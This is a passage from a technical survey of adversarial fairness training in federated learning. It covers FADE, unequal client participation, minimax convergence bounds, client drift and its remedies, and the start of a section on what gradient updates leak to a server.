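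The two values of *b* cancel, leaving a positive *a*, so the averaged adversary gives a higher probability of "man" when *z* is larger. Neither phone could have produced this result alone, because *a* comes from the difference between 0.6 and 0.2. In the next round, the reversed gradient lowers *z* on the man's phone and raises it on the woman's, which brings the groups closer together. The cancellation is exact here because both phones took part and each took only one step.

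### Other models trained on one class per client

When each client holds data from only one group, the adversary has to learn a classification problem in which each client holds a single class. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem, motivated by face and speaker recognition, where every user is a class. The model turns a photo into a vector, learns another vector for each user, and picks the user whose vector is most similar. Normal training pulls a photo towards its owner's vector and pushes it away from the others. If a phone receives only its owner's vector, training can only pull, and the easiest way to do that is to put every photo and every user at the same point. On CIFAR-10, this gave 9.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while training with all classes gave 92.4%.

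Yu and colleagues had the server push the users' vectors apart after each round, which brought accuracy back to 92.4%. Fixing the ten vectors at random values so that they could not merge gave 92.1%. With 670,091 product labels, fixed vectors reached only 4.3%, while the server's correction reached 33.1%. An adversary for sex is closer to the ten-class case, since its two outputs are probabilities that add up to one and cannot merge. An attribute with many related values could be harder. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring Label Correlations* (2024) objects that the correction separates closely related classes as much as unrelated ones.

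Moleri, Internò and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *FederatedFactory*, they write that training a shared classifier "fails unconditionally" when each client has one class, and report 11.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They instead have each client train an image generator on its own class and send it to the server once. The server generates a balanced dataset and trains a classifier on it, which reached 90.57%. "Unconditionally" is too strong, since Yu and colleagues reached 92.1% with fixed vectors. The generator method would also suit phones badly, because Moleri and colleagues designed it for a few organisations with powerful computers, and a generator trained on one person's records could reproduce them.

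### How FADE trains with one group per client

Hong and colleagues designed FADE for clients that each hold data from only one group. The server averages the encoder, the predictor and the adversary. It picks the clients for each round uniformly at random, and a client's sex is used only in that client's own loss. Hong and colleagues point out that this loss is one-sided, because a man's phone computes only log *D* and a woman's phone computes only log(1 − *D*).

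After the warm-up, λ follows a schedule from Ganin and colleagues, rising steeply to 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point, then flattening. Clients can opt out of the adversarial part in any round, so one group may train the adversary much more often than the other.

### The best adversary when groups take part unequally

Take one client from each group. Client 1 is active with probability $a_1$ and client 2 with probability $a_2$, and their representations have distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$. Averaged over many rounds, the adversary maximises

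$$a_1\,\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[\log D(z)]+a_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_2}[\log(1-D(z))]$$

The adversary can choose its output separately for each *z*, so it maximises $a_1p_1\log D + a_2p_2\log(1-D)$ at every point. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a_1p_1/D = a_2p_2/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(z)=\frac{a_1p_1(z)}{a_1p_1(z)+a_2p_2(z)}$$

The encoder then makes the resulting maximum as small as it can. Write $\bar p=(a_1p_1+a_2p_2)/(a_1+a_2)$ for the mixture of the two distributions. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives

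$$a_1\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,\bar p)+a_2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,\bar p)+a_1\log a_1+a_2\log a_2-(a_1+a_2)\log(a_1+a_2)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Only the first two terms depend on the encoder, so the minimum occurs when $p_1=p_2$, however rarely one group takes part. Hong and colleagues prove that matching the groups is sufficient, and the same formula shows that it is also necessary if both clients sometimes take part and the adversary is optimal.

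The paper's theorem has a plus sign before the last term, but the derivation gives a minus. With $a_1=a_2=1$, the minimum is −2 log 2, or about −1.39. A plus sign would make it 1.39, but the objective is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it cannot be positive.

The theorem also relies on the adversary changing slowly, because the derivation averages over which clients take part before it optimises the adversary. If the adversary reached its optimum within every round, it would go back to always answering "man" in any round with only men's phones.

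Even when matching is the optimum, training may not reach it. Suppose a representation is twice as common in group 1 as in group 2. If both groups take part equally, the best adversary outputs 0.67 for that representation, compared with 0.50 for one that is equally common in both groups. If $a_1$ is 0.05 and $a_2$ is 0.95, the outputs are 0.095 and 0.05. The same difference between the groups now changes the output by 0.045 instead of 0.17, so an adversary with limited training could easily miss it. That adversary would still look accurate, because always answering "group 2" is right 95% of the time.

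Unequal participation also reduces how much the encoder can lower the objective by removing group differences. Suppose two-thirds of group 1 and one-third of group 2 have a long job history, and the representation records only whether someone has one. The KL terms add up to 0.057 when both participation rates are 0.5, but to 0.011 when the rates are 0.05 and 0.95, so removing the same difference lowers the objective only a fifth as much. Hong and colleagues prove more generally that if the logarithms of the two groups' distributions never differ by more than ε, the discrepancy that the adversary can detect is of order $a_1\varepsilon/(a_1+a_2)$ when $a_1$ is much smaller than $a_2$. They warn that training then needs more rounds and may fail to converge because the gradients vanish.

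Opting out is only one cause of unequal participation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that language models may over-represent people with fast internet connections or expensive phones, because their devices finish more rounds. This bias can be hard to notice, since evaluation usually runs on the same devices. One proposed remedy is to weight each contribution according to the device's model, connection or location. Weighting by sex would be more direct, but the server would have to know each client's sex, which FADE is designed to avoid.

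### Squaring the adversarial loss

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to replace each client's adversarial objective *L*, the average log-probability that the adversary gives to the client's true group, with −½*L*². This multiplies the gradient by the absolute value of *L*, so clients whose group the adversary recognises badly count for more, without the server needing to know their group.

In the example with rates of 0.05 and 0.95, suppose the groups already match and the adversary outputs 0.05. The size of *L* is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, for the rare group and −ln 0.95, or 0.05, for the common group, so the rare group's gradient grows about 58-fold relative to the other's. The best adversary still follows the formula for $D^*$, but with each participation rate multiplied by that group's average loss, and its output settles at 0.23 when the groups match. For a few people whose representation is twice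 as common in the rare group, the output is 0.37. This 14-point rise is close to the 17 points that equal participation would give. A second formula in the paper squares each record's loss before averaging instead of after. With that formula, the output for those people would rise only from 0.23 to 0.28, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which one the code uses.

When the groups take part equally, squaring the loss cuts the adversarial gradient by about 30% once the groups match, because the adversary then outputs 0.5 and the size of *L* is 0.69 for everyone. This may help explain why Hong and colleagues found the original loss better for balanced groups.

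They derived the squared loss heuristically and justify it by analogy with earlier work by Tian Li and colleagues, whose method gives more weight to clients with high losses so that the model serves all clients about equally well. Treating clients equally well does not generally mean treating groups equally well. Papadaki and colleagues prove that when every group has at least one client made up entirely of its members, a model that minimises the loss of the worst-off client also minimises the loss of the worst-off group. In their tests with 40 clients on census, employment and image data, a method that protects the worst-off client performed like their group-based method only when each client held a single group. The proof assumes that a group's data looks the same at every client, which is doubtful for phones, since two men may use theirs very differently.

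### When matching the groups erases the task

Suppose three men's phones each hold records of a single activity, one of walking, one of cycling and one of sleeping, while a woman's phone holds all three in equal shares. The groups match if the average of the men's three distributions equals the woman's distribution:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[p(z\mid\text{walking})+p(z\mid\text{cycling})+p(z\mid\text{sleeping})\right]=p_2(z)$$

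One solution puts each activity in its own region, with the woman's walking records beside the man's. Another gives all three men's phones the distribution $p_2$, which makes a man's walking records look like a mixture of all three activities. With either solution the adversary does no better than chance, but the second, which Hong and colleagues call user collapse, is useless for recognising activities. It can happen because the reversed gradient on the walking man's phone moves his records to wherever the adversary's output is closer to "woman", and not specifically toward the records of women who are walking.

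They propose rewarding the encoder for keeping information about the activity in the representation. Their printed formula adds this information term to a loss that the encoder minimises, which would remove the information, so the term should be subtracted instead. The term is hard to estimate from small samples, so they use substitutes. When the clients have task labels, the task loss already rewards the encoder for keeping this information. When they do not, the adversary can take the predicted activity as input along with the representation. It then compares walking men with walking women, much as an adversary given the true label does for equalized odds.

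### Domain adaptation experiments

Most of Hong and colleagues' experiments are on domain adaptation. The "group" in these experiments is the kind of picture a client holds, and only clients in one group, the source domain, have task labels. The other clients form the target domain.

One experiment on unequal participation used two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, with one client for each. Only one client trained in each round, so the adversary never trained on both groups in the same round. The target client's chance of being picked varied from 5% to 95%, and training ran for 8,600 rounds of 10 local steps each. With the original loss, target accuracy fell as participation became more uneven, the training curves fluctuated without settling, and the adversarial loss hardly decreased. The squared loss reduced these problems, but the federated models still reached only about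 90% to 97% accuracy, compared with over 98% for the best centralised methods.

The test for user collapse used photographs of office objects from the Office (31 classes) and OfficeHome (65 classes) datasets. One labelled client held every class, and three unlabelled clients each held 20 of the Office classes or 45 of the OfficeHome classes, with some overlap. The table gives average accuracy over nine pairs of domains. DANN is the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, CDAN also gives the adversary the predicted classes, and SHOT adapts a trained model to unlabelled data without an adversary.

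| Method | Centralised | Federated, IID target clients | Federated, non-IID target clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 76.1% | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| CDAN | 81.7% | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| SHOT | 83.1% | 83.6% | 76.8% |

With non-IID clients, federated DANN did worse on average than a federated model that trained on the labelled client alone, which scored 72.2%. DANN beat that model on six of the nine pairs, but on the other three its accuracy was between 34.9% and 46.4%, with standard deviations of 27 to 37 points. Some runs must have collapsed while others worked, so a developer who trained once could get either result.

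CDAN avoided these failures and came within a point of its centralised version. However, the paper's discussion describes these runs as CDAN combined with SHOT, so some of the gain over DANN may come from SHOT rather than from conditioning the adversary. On VisDA-C, a larger dataset for adapting from synthetic images to real ones, federated DANN reached 56.4%, SHOT 69.2% and the combination of CDAN and SHOT 73.1%. Centralised SHOT reached 82.9%, well above all three federated results.

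### Fairness experiments

Hong and colleagues tested fairness on two datasets. They measured the equalized odds gap as the sum of the two differences in error rates, as Madras and colleagues do, and reported the results only in graphs.

In an experiment on the Adult census data, one client held all the women's records, and the men's were divided among one, two, four or eight clients. Two clients trained in each of 8,000 rounds. With eight male clients, the female client took part in only two rounds out of nine on average, and in the others the adversary received only men's data. Without an adversary, the gap between men and women widened as the number of male clients grew. The squared loss reduced the gap most when there were many male clients, and the original loss worked better with one male and one female client. Accuracy was roughly 80% to 85%, close to that of the model without an adversary.

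This experiment is the best evidence that an averaged adversary can work when no client holds more than one group, but the test was easy. Each client took a single local step per round, so the clients' models had almost no room to drift apart. There were also at most nine clients, each with thousands of records, which is very different from a large population of phones. The adversary received only the representation, so it was trained towards demographic parity, but the graphs show equalized odds. The equalized odds gap narrowed, but the experiment does not show whether the training achieved demographic parity.

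The second dataset is closer to real use. It contains sensor readings of older people walking and using computers at home, and the task is to detect mild cognitive impairment, an early stage of decline that can lead to Alzheimer's disease. Women make up more than 94% of the full dataset. Hong and colleagues selected 26 people, 6 men and 20 women, so that half had a stable diagnosis of impairment. Each person was one client, with 39 samples on average.

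The number of clients per round varied from 5 to 26. Without an adversary, the equalized odds gap was above 0.2. The squared loss reduced the gap in every case, but the original loss failed to do so in most cases. When fewer than ten clients trained per round, even the model without an adversary became fairer, perhaps because random selection kept the women from dominating every round. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are described as training scores, so they may overstate how well the model would do on new people. The data also include only six men, so misclassifying one man's records could greatly change the men's error rates and therefore the gap.

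## Why is convergence harder than in centralised training?

Adversarial training can fail to converge even on a single machine. The encoder and the adversary push the same objective in opposite directions, and a gradient step by each does not necessarily bring them closer to the solution. Federation makes this worse because clients train separately between rounds, take different numbers of steps and miss some rounds. Liang and colleagues' guarantee of an invariant representation holds only at the solution of the minimax problem, so it does not cover federated training that stops elsewhere.

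### Circling the solution on one machine

Let *x* be the gap between men's and women's average representations, and let *y* be the weight the adversary puts on the representation when predicting sex. Near the point where the groups match, the adversary's objective is roughly a constant plus a multiple of *xy*. The adversary raises it by giving *y* the same sign as *x*, and the encoder lowers it by moving *x* in the direction opposite to *y*'s sign. The solution is *x* = *y* = 0, where the groups have the same average and the adversary puts no weight on the representation.

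If both sides take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment, the new values are *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* + 0.1*x*. Their squares add up to 1.01(*x*² + *y*²), so every step takes the pair further from the solution, and after 100 steps the distance is 1.01⁵⁰ = 1.64 times what it was. The path is a widening spiral. A positive gap raises the adversary's weight, the larger weight drives the gap below zero, the adversary reverses its weight, and the cycle starts again. The outcome depends on the update rule:

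| Update rule, step size 0.1, starting at *x* = 1, *y* = 0 | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Encoder and adversary step at the same time | 1.64 |
| Encoder steps, then the adversary responds to the new *x* | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Same time, with a penalty of 0.25*y*² on the adversary | 0.14 |

Alternating the model and adversary updates stops the parameters from spiralling outward, but they still circle the solution. Wasif and colleagues alternate the updates in this way within each local step. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. Deng and Mahdavi (2021), in *Local Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent*, credit Korpelevich with inventing it for problems of this form. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) cites a convergence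 rate for a version with local steps when the objective is convex in one set of parameters and concave in the other. The penalty works best here because it discourages large adversary weights, which damps the motion.

Failure to converge can have legal consequences. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) trains an adversary so that a customer's price does not depend on a protected attribute. It warns that adversarial training is often unstable, and that a retailer risks breaking group fairness rules if training does not converge.

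### Client drift

Client drift can occur even if the encoder stays fixed. Suppose two clients of equal weight train a shared adversary with one parameter, *a*. Client 1's loss is ½*a*², which is lowest at 0 and has curvature 1. Client 2's loss is 2(*a* − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and has curvature 4. The sum of the two losses is lowest at *a* = 0.80, closer to client 2's optimum because its loss rises more steeply.

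| Local steps per round | Step size | Where the averaged adversary settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| So many that each client reaches its own optimum | 0.1 | 0.50 |

In ten steps of size 0.1, client 2 covers 99% of the distance to its optimum and client 1 covers 65%. Averaging loses most of the information about whose loss was steeper, and if both clients reach their optima, the server gets the midpoint. Extra rounds don't help, because at 0.60 the clients' local changes in a round cancel out. Smaller steps bring the average closer to 0.80 but slow down training.

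The encoder then receives gradients from an adversary with *a* = 0.60 and may learn to defeat it, although the adversary with *a* = 0.80 could still detect sex. A developer who looks only at the shared adversary's score would not notice this.

The spiral also makes drift worse. In the *xy* example, the difference between two clients' copies follows the same update rule as the copies, so it also grows with every simultaneous step. In ordinary minimisation of a convex loss, small steps on the same loss never push two copies apart. For this reason, Deng and Mahdavi could not reuse the existing bounds on drift. Their own bound, for clients with identically distributed data and an objective that is strongly convex for one side and strongly concave for the other, contains the factor $(1+(L-\mu)\eta)^{2\tau}$, where η is the step size, τ the number of local steps, and *L* and μ the largest and smallest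 curvature. If *L* − μ is 1 and η is 0.1, the factor is 6.7 for 10 local steps and about 190 million for 100. This is only an upper bound, but it means the theory allows many local steps only if they are very small.

*Efficient Algorithms for Federated Saddle Point Optimization* (Hou, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on the number of rounds that includes a term for differences between clients. This term is √κ times the corresponding term for minimisation, where κ, the condition number, is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If κ is 100, the term is ten times as large. Taking more local steps per round does not reduce it.

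*EFFGAN* (2022) shows this effect in image generators trained against an adversary. When clients held different collections of handwritten digits, a generator and adversary averaged across clients did much worse as the clients made more local passes over their data.

### Unequal steps and absent clients

A client that takes more local steps moves its model further, so it has more influence on the average. Sharma, Panda and Joshi (2023), in *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity*, prove that training then converges for a different objective, in which each client's weight is proportional to its intended weight multiplied by its number of steps. For example, two clients with equal intended weights that take two and five steps get weights of 2/7 and 5/7.

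In the example with optima at 0 and 1, this moves the joint optimum from 0.80 to 0.91 if client 2 takes the five steps, or to 0.62 if client 1 does. These figures assume steps small enough that drift adds little. If client 1 has only women's records, client 2 has only men's, and client 2 takes the five steps, men count two and a half times as much as women in the adversary's objective. This has the same effect as the unequal participation described in the previous section.

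Standard federated averaging causes this mismatch whenever clients differ in size. In the earlier example, the larger bank took 800 steps a round and the smaller one 200, and the server already weighted their updates 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the number of steps gives 640 and 40, so the larger bank's effective weight is 0.94 rather than 0.8. A group found mostly at small banks loses influence on both the task and the adversary.

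If a client has the sensitive attribute for only some of its records, it may take fewer steps on the adversary than on the encoder. The client's effective weight in the server's average then differs between the two models, so a server that corrects for step counts should make the correction separately for each model.

Uneven client participation also biases the objective. In *FEDERAGE*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) prove that when the server does not know how often clients take part, plain averaging of convex losses minimises an objective that weights each client by its frequency of participation. In their example, three clients take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, so each of the two rarer clients has a weight of 5% instead of 20%. Their proof covers only minimisation, but a minimax problem includes a minimisation, so the same bias is likely.

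Even if the server picks clients uniformly at random, the error is large. Sharma, Panda and Joshi find that the biggest term in their bound is

$$\frac{n-P}{n-1}\;\sigma_G^2\,\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{P\,T}}$$

where *P* of the *n* clients train in each of *T* rounds and $\sigma_G$ measures how much their gradients differ. The term is zero if everyone takes part or all clients have the same data. Otherwise, it grows with the number of local steps, and quadrupling them doubles it. Local steps therefore do not reduce the number of rounds needed, which was the reason for taking them.

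Earlier analyses of ordinary minimisation reached the same conclusion, but Malinovskii (2026) has since proved, in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, that local steps can save communication in minimisation even when only some clients take part. The minimax results below include no equivalent.

### An adversary that lags behind the encoder

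The best adversary depends on the encoder, so it changes throughout training. In each round of federated averaging, each client fits an adversary to its own local encoder. The server then averages these adversaries and sends the result out with an averaged encoder that none of them trained on. The encoder therefore trains against a poorly matched adversary for the first steps of the next round.

An adversary that stays on the client can lag much further behind. If 5% of clients take part in each round, a client waits 20 rounds on average between turns. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a shared model trained against local adversaries, but only for the case where every client takes part in every round. It leaves partial participation open because an outdated adversary may break the proof.

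Resetting the adversary each round, as RESFL does, avoids this but leaves the adversary weak until it has trained for a while. *FedGenSC* (Abou Fares, Al Kakoun and colleagues, 2026) also creates a new adversary each round, but strengthens it by freezing the encoder and training the adversary for five steps for every step of the model it opposes. That model is a generator that corrects text before transmission over a noisy radio channel. This approach requires more computation on the client.

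### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Local stochastic gradient descent ascent, or local SGDA, extends federated averaging to minimax problems. Clients take several steps on the model and the adversary, and the server averages both. FADE is a specific case of this method.

The theorems measure progress by how well the encoder and predictor do against the best possible adversary. Here *x* denotes the parameters of the encoder and predictor, *y* denotes the adversary's parameters, and Φ(*x*) is the value of the objective when *y* is optimal. Training has reached accuracy ε when the slope of Φ is at most ε, so no small change to the encoder or predictor would lower Φ quickly. When the objective is only concave in *y*, the theorems use the slope of a smoothed version of Φ.

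Even exact convergence in this sense does not guarantee fairness, because a neural network can have many points where the slope is zero, and at some of them the best adversary may still detect a person's sex.

The guarantees depend on how the objective changes with the adversary's parameters while the encoder is fixed:

- **Strongly concave:** the objective curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount μ, so there is exactly one best adversary. A logistic adversary whose loss includes a penalty on the squared size of its weights is in this class, and the penalty determines μ.
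- **Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL):** the objective may have bumps and several equally good maxima, but its slope is steep wherever its value is far below the maximum. Training cannot get stuck at a false peak.
- **Concave:** the objective never curves upwards, but its top may be flat, so the best adversary can change abruptly when the encoder changes slightly. A logistic adversary without a penalty is in this class.
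- **One-point-concave:** the objective may curve upwards in places, but the gradient always points at least partly towards a best adversary.

A deep adversary is not concave in its weights and in general belongs to none of these classes. Sharma, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Minimax Optimization*, cite evidence that the PL condition holds for neural networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their data, and observations of one-point-concave behaviour during training. An adversary with one or two small layers may have too few parameters for the PL condition to hold. Without such structure, a general guarantee is unlikely, since Yashwanth and colleagues note that finding even an approximate local solution to a general minimax problem is PPAD-complete, or as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

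The table gives the number of gradients each client computes and the number of communication rounds, keeping only the dependence on ε. The figures for 2023 assume that all clients take part, have equal weights and take the same number of steps.

| Adversary's objective | One machine, simple descent ascent | Deng and Mahdavi, 2021 | Sharma and colleagues, 2022 | Sharma and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
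| Strongly concave | $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients | $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds | $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds | $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds |
| PL | $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients | $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds | $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds | $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds |
| Concave | $\epsilon^{-8}$ gradients | Not analysed | $\epsilon^{-8}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-7}$ rounds | $\epsilon^{-8}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds |
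| One-point-concave | $\epsilon^{-8}$ gradients | $\epsilon^{-12}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-8}$ rounds | $\epsilon^{-8}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-7}$ rounds | $\epsilon^{-8}$ gradients, $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds |

With a strongly concave adversary, halving ε takes 16 times as many gradients and, under the 2023 result, 4 times as many rounds. With an adversary that is only concave, it takes 256 times as many gradients and 16 times as many rounds. This is a good reason to add the penalty to a logistic adversary, but the penalty also weakens the adversary, so a low score is less reliable evidence that the representation hides sex.

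Since 2022, the known bounds on the number of gradients have had the same power of $\epsilon$ in a federation as on one machine, and in most cases the work per client is also inversely proportional to the number of clients. For concave adversaries, the federated bounds match only those of simple descent ascent. Single-machine methods that nearly solve the adversary's problem before each encoder step need fewer gradients, $\epsilon^{-6}$, and Sharma, Panda and Joshi describe achieving this without a nested loop as an open problem.

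The price of federation is therefore in communication, in the terms that depend on differences between clients, and in the assumptions. The 2022 bound for the strongly concave and PL classes has an extra term, caused by local steps, of the order of

$$\kappa^2(\tau-1)^2\left[\eta_y^2(\sigma^2+\varsigma_y^2)+\eta_x^2\varsigma_x^2\right]$$

Here τ is the number of local steps, $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$ are the step sizes for the model and the adversary, σ² is the noise from small batches, and $\varsigma_x$ and $\varsigma_y$ measure how much the clients' gradients differ for the model and for the adversary. The term is zero if clients average after every step, and it is about five times as large with 10 local steps as with 5. The theorem also requires $\eta_x$ to be at most $\eta_y/(8\kappa^2)$, so differences between clients' adversary gradients have a much larger coefficient than differences between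 their encoder gradients. Banks whose customers differ mainly in how sex relates to the other fields are therefore the hard case.

The required step sizes are far from common practice. If κ is 10, the adversary's steps must be at least 800 times as large as the encoder's, and if κ is 100, at least 80,000 times. Methods that use gradient reversal usually use a single step size throughout. *FedAU2* (2025), a federated recommender system that hides users' gender or age, also applies λ to the adversary's loss, which slows the adversary when λ is small. Applying λ only in the reversal layer is closer to the theory.

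Some assumptions also fail for simple models. In the earlier one-weight example of a training round, the curvature of the adversary's loss is *e*², where *e* is the encoder's weight. The encoder can hide sex by shrinking *e*, but the curvature then goes to zero and strong concavity is lost. A penalty on the adversary's weight prevents this. But the gradients also contain products of the encoder's and adversary's weights, so their rate of change is bounded, as all these theorems require, only if the weights stay within limits. The 2023 result for one-point-concave adversaries also assumes that all clients have the same best adversary, which rules out the example with optima at 0 and 1.

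Recent work has relaxed other conditions. *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2025) studies gradient noise with occasional extreme values, and reports finding no earlier federated minimax method that handles such noise by clipping or normalising gradients. Yashwanth and colleagues analyse local adversaries confined to a bounded set. In the concave case, their bounds match the orders of the 2023 result, with $\epsilon^{-8}$ gradients and $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds. In the PL case, their bound includes an error proportional to the adversary's gradient noise that no choice of step size removes. They attribute this error to the server never averaging out the adversaries' noise.

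That explanation is doubtful, because the 2022 bound has no such floor even with a single client, when there are no other clients to average out the noise. The floor may come from the limits on the adversary's parameters or from the method of proof. Yashwanth and colleagues remove it by having each client store a snapshot of the model and the adversary at the start of a round and use that snapshot to cancel most of the noise in later gradients.

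### What each remedy corrects

Some remedies reduce drift and others only compensate for its side effects, as the example of two clients with optima at 0 and 1 illustrates. The runs in the table start from *a* = 0 and take ten local steps per round.

| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, local step size 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
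| Plain averaging, local step size 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Local step size 0.01, server step size 4 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Control variates, local step size 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The server step size multiplies the average change that clients send back. Small local steps limit drift, and a large server step makes up the lost speed. Sharma, Panda and Joshi used this combination to reduce the number of rounds from $\epsilon^{-3}$ to $\epsilon^{-2}$ in the PL class. FADE's server instead moves only halfway towards the average, which damps fluctuations but slows training.

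Normalised updates correct the bias from unequal numbers of steps by dividing each client's total change by the number of steps it took. Each client's influence on the shared model then matches the weight the server gives it. Sharma, Panda and Joshi tested this by training an image classifier to resist small harmful changes to its inputs, with 15 clients that each made a random number of local passes. Their method did better than two versions of local SGDA without normalisation. Normalisation does not remove drift, so two clients that take ten steps each would still settle at 0.60.

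Control variates correct drift directly. Each client takes its current gradient, subtracts its own gradient at the point where the round started, and adds the average of all clients' gradients at that point. Suppose the shared adversary's parameter is 0.80 at the start of the round, where client 1's gradient is 0.8 and client 2's is −0.8, so the average is zero. With the correction, neither client moves, whereas in plain averaging each would move toward its own optimum.

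Hou and colleagues adapt SCAFFOLD, a minimisation method that uses control variates, to minimax problems and show that the adapted method removes the worst-case dependence on differences between clients. It requires every client to compute a gradient on all its data at each synchronisation and to exchange this gradient, as well as the model, with the server. Hou and colleagues find that when clients differ greatly, a method with no local steps does better than the plain control variates. In that method, clients instead compute more accurate gradients at a shared point, and the server takes an extragradient step. The paper matches this method's worst-case number of rounds with local steps only by adding an acceleration technique.

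A client with little data, or with only one group, may have an adversary loss that is nearly flat in some directions. *Federated Optimization under Averaged Strong Convexity Assumption* (2026) proves that SCAFFOLD and a related method, FedDyn, still converge quickly if the average of the clients' losses curves upwards everywhere. The proof covers only minimisation, so it would apply to training an adversary against a fixed encoder, but not to training the two together.

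Momentum averages recent gradients, which reduces the noise from small batches. Sharma and colleagues proved in 2022 that a momentum version of local SGDA has the same convergence rates as the plain version. Its bound still contains terms for differences between clients, so momentum does not correct drift, but the momentum version did better in their experiments. In one experiment, 20 clients classified pictures of clothing while an adversary raised the weight of the classes with the highest loss. Training with five or ten local steps took fewer rounds to reach 50% accuracy on the worst class than training with one, and momentum helped further. They call this fair classification, but the adversary is a set of ten class weights and does not predict anyone's sensitive attribute.

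Extra steps help an adversary that lags behind the encoder. *FairVFL* (2022), a method for vertical federation, takes a single adversary step before each adversarial update to the encoder, because the best adversary is usually hard to find. In horizontal federation, extra steps can make training worse. If clients run them locally, each adversary moves further towards its own client's optimum, and if each client has only one group, its adversary may learn to give the same answer every time. Deng and Mahdavi's local SGDA+ instead computes the adversary's gradients against a stored copy of the encoder that it updates only occasionally, so the adversary's target stays fixed between updates.

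A schedule for λ limits how strongly the encoder is updated against the adversary. In the *xy* example, multiplying the encoder's step by λ = 0.1 reduces the spiral's growth over 100 steps from 64% to about 5%, if distance is measured in a way that accounts for the different step sizes. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) tested three values of this weight in a recommender system trained on one machine. Training was stable at 0.001, less stable at 0.01 and unstable at 0.1, and both accuracy and fairness got worse as the weight rose. A warm-up, as in FADE, would delay this instability but not prevent it if the final weight is too high.

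*Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) adjusts λ during training. After each pass over the data, it measures the fairness gap and changes λ in proportion to it, keeping λ between 0.1 and 1. A federation could do the same only if the server could measure the gap across all clients. The paper on personalised pricing directly penalises the difference between groups' average prices, which maintains some pressure towards fairness if the adversary does not converge. This penalty also requires averages for whole groups.

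The last option is to keep the adversaries local rather than average them. Abou Fares and colleagues measured the quality of reconstructed sentences with BLEU-1, which reflects the share of words that match the original. At a medium noise level, the score was 0.60 with local adversaries, 0.23 with averaged ones and 0.22 with no adversary. Averaged adversaries did worse than no adversary at three of the seven noise levels. Part of the gain over having no adversary may come from the larger model, but model size does not explain the gap between local and averaged adversaries.

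Yashwanth and colleagues found a similar advantage with ten clients that classified handwritten digits as low or high. Colour matched the correct answer in 80% of the training pictures but was useless in the test. Each client's adversary put more weight on the combination of colour and answer that the model did worst on. Accuracy on the worst combination was 0.2% with ordinary training, 52% with a shared adversary and 72% with local ones. On a second task, sorting bank customers' questions by topic, local adversaries raised the worst client's accuracy from 34% to 38% but lowered the average by about one percentage point.

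These experiments show that averaging can ruin an adversary, but their conditions favour local adversaries more than fairness training would. Each client could check its own sentences without help, and every client in the digit experiment had enough pictures of all four combinations. Where men and women use different banks, or each phone holds data from only one group, clients have to share the adversary, so developers have to reduce drift by other means, such as frequent averaging, small local steps or control variates.

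## What can the adversary's updates reveal about a client?

A client's updates can reveal information about its records even if the records never leave the client, because the parameters it sends back depend on the data it trained on. Salazar and colleagues list attacks that deduce sensitive information from shared updates as one of the risks of federated learning. Adversarial debiasing makes this risk more direct because the client trains the adversary on the sensitive attribute itself, so the adversary's update depends on the information the client wants to keep private.

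The server is in the best position to learn about a client from its updates. Researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious server, which *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes as one that follows the protocol but may try to reconstruct private data from the updates it receives. A malicious server would also change the model or the training procedure to make clients leak more, although clients can sometimes detect the resulting anomalies. An eavesdropper on a client's unencrypted connection sees whatever the client sends. Other clients see only averages. People who use the finished model see its predictions, and also its representations if they have a copy of the model.

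The server receives all three parts of the model under FADE, the encoder and predictor under RESFL, and only the predictor under LG-FedAvg.

### Reading the group mix from one gradient

Take the adversary from the example of the two phones, which outputs *D* = σ(*az* + *b*), the probability that a person is a man. Let *s* be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A client with *n* records trains the adversary on the cross-entropy loss

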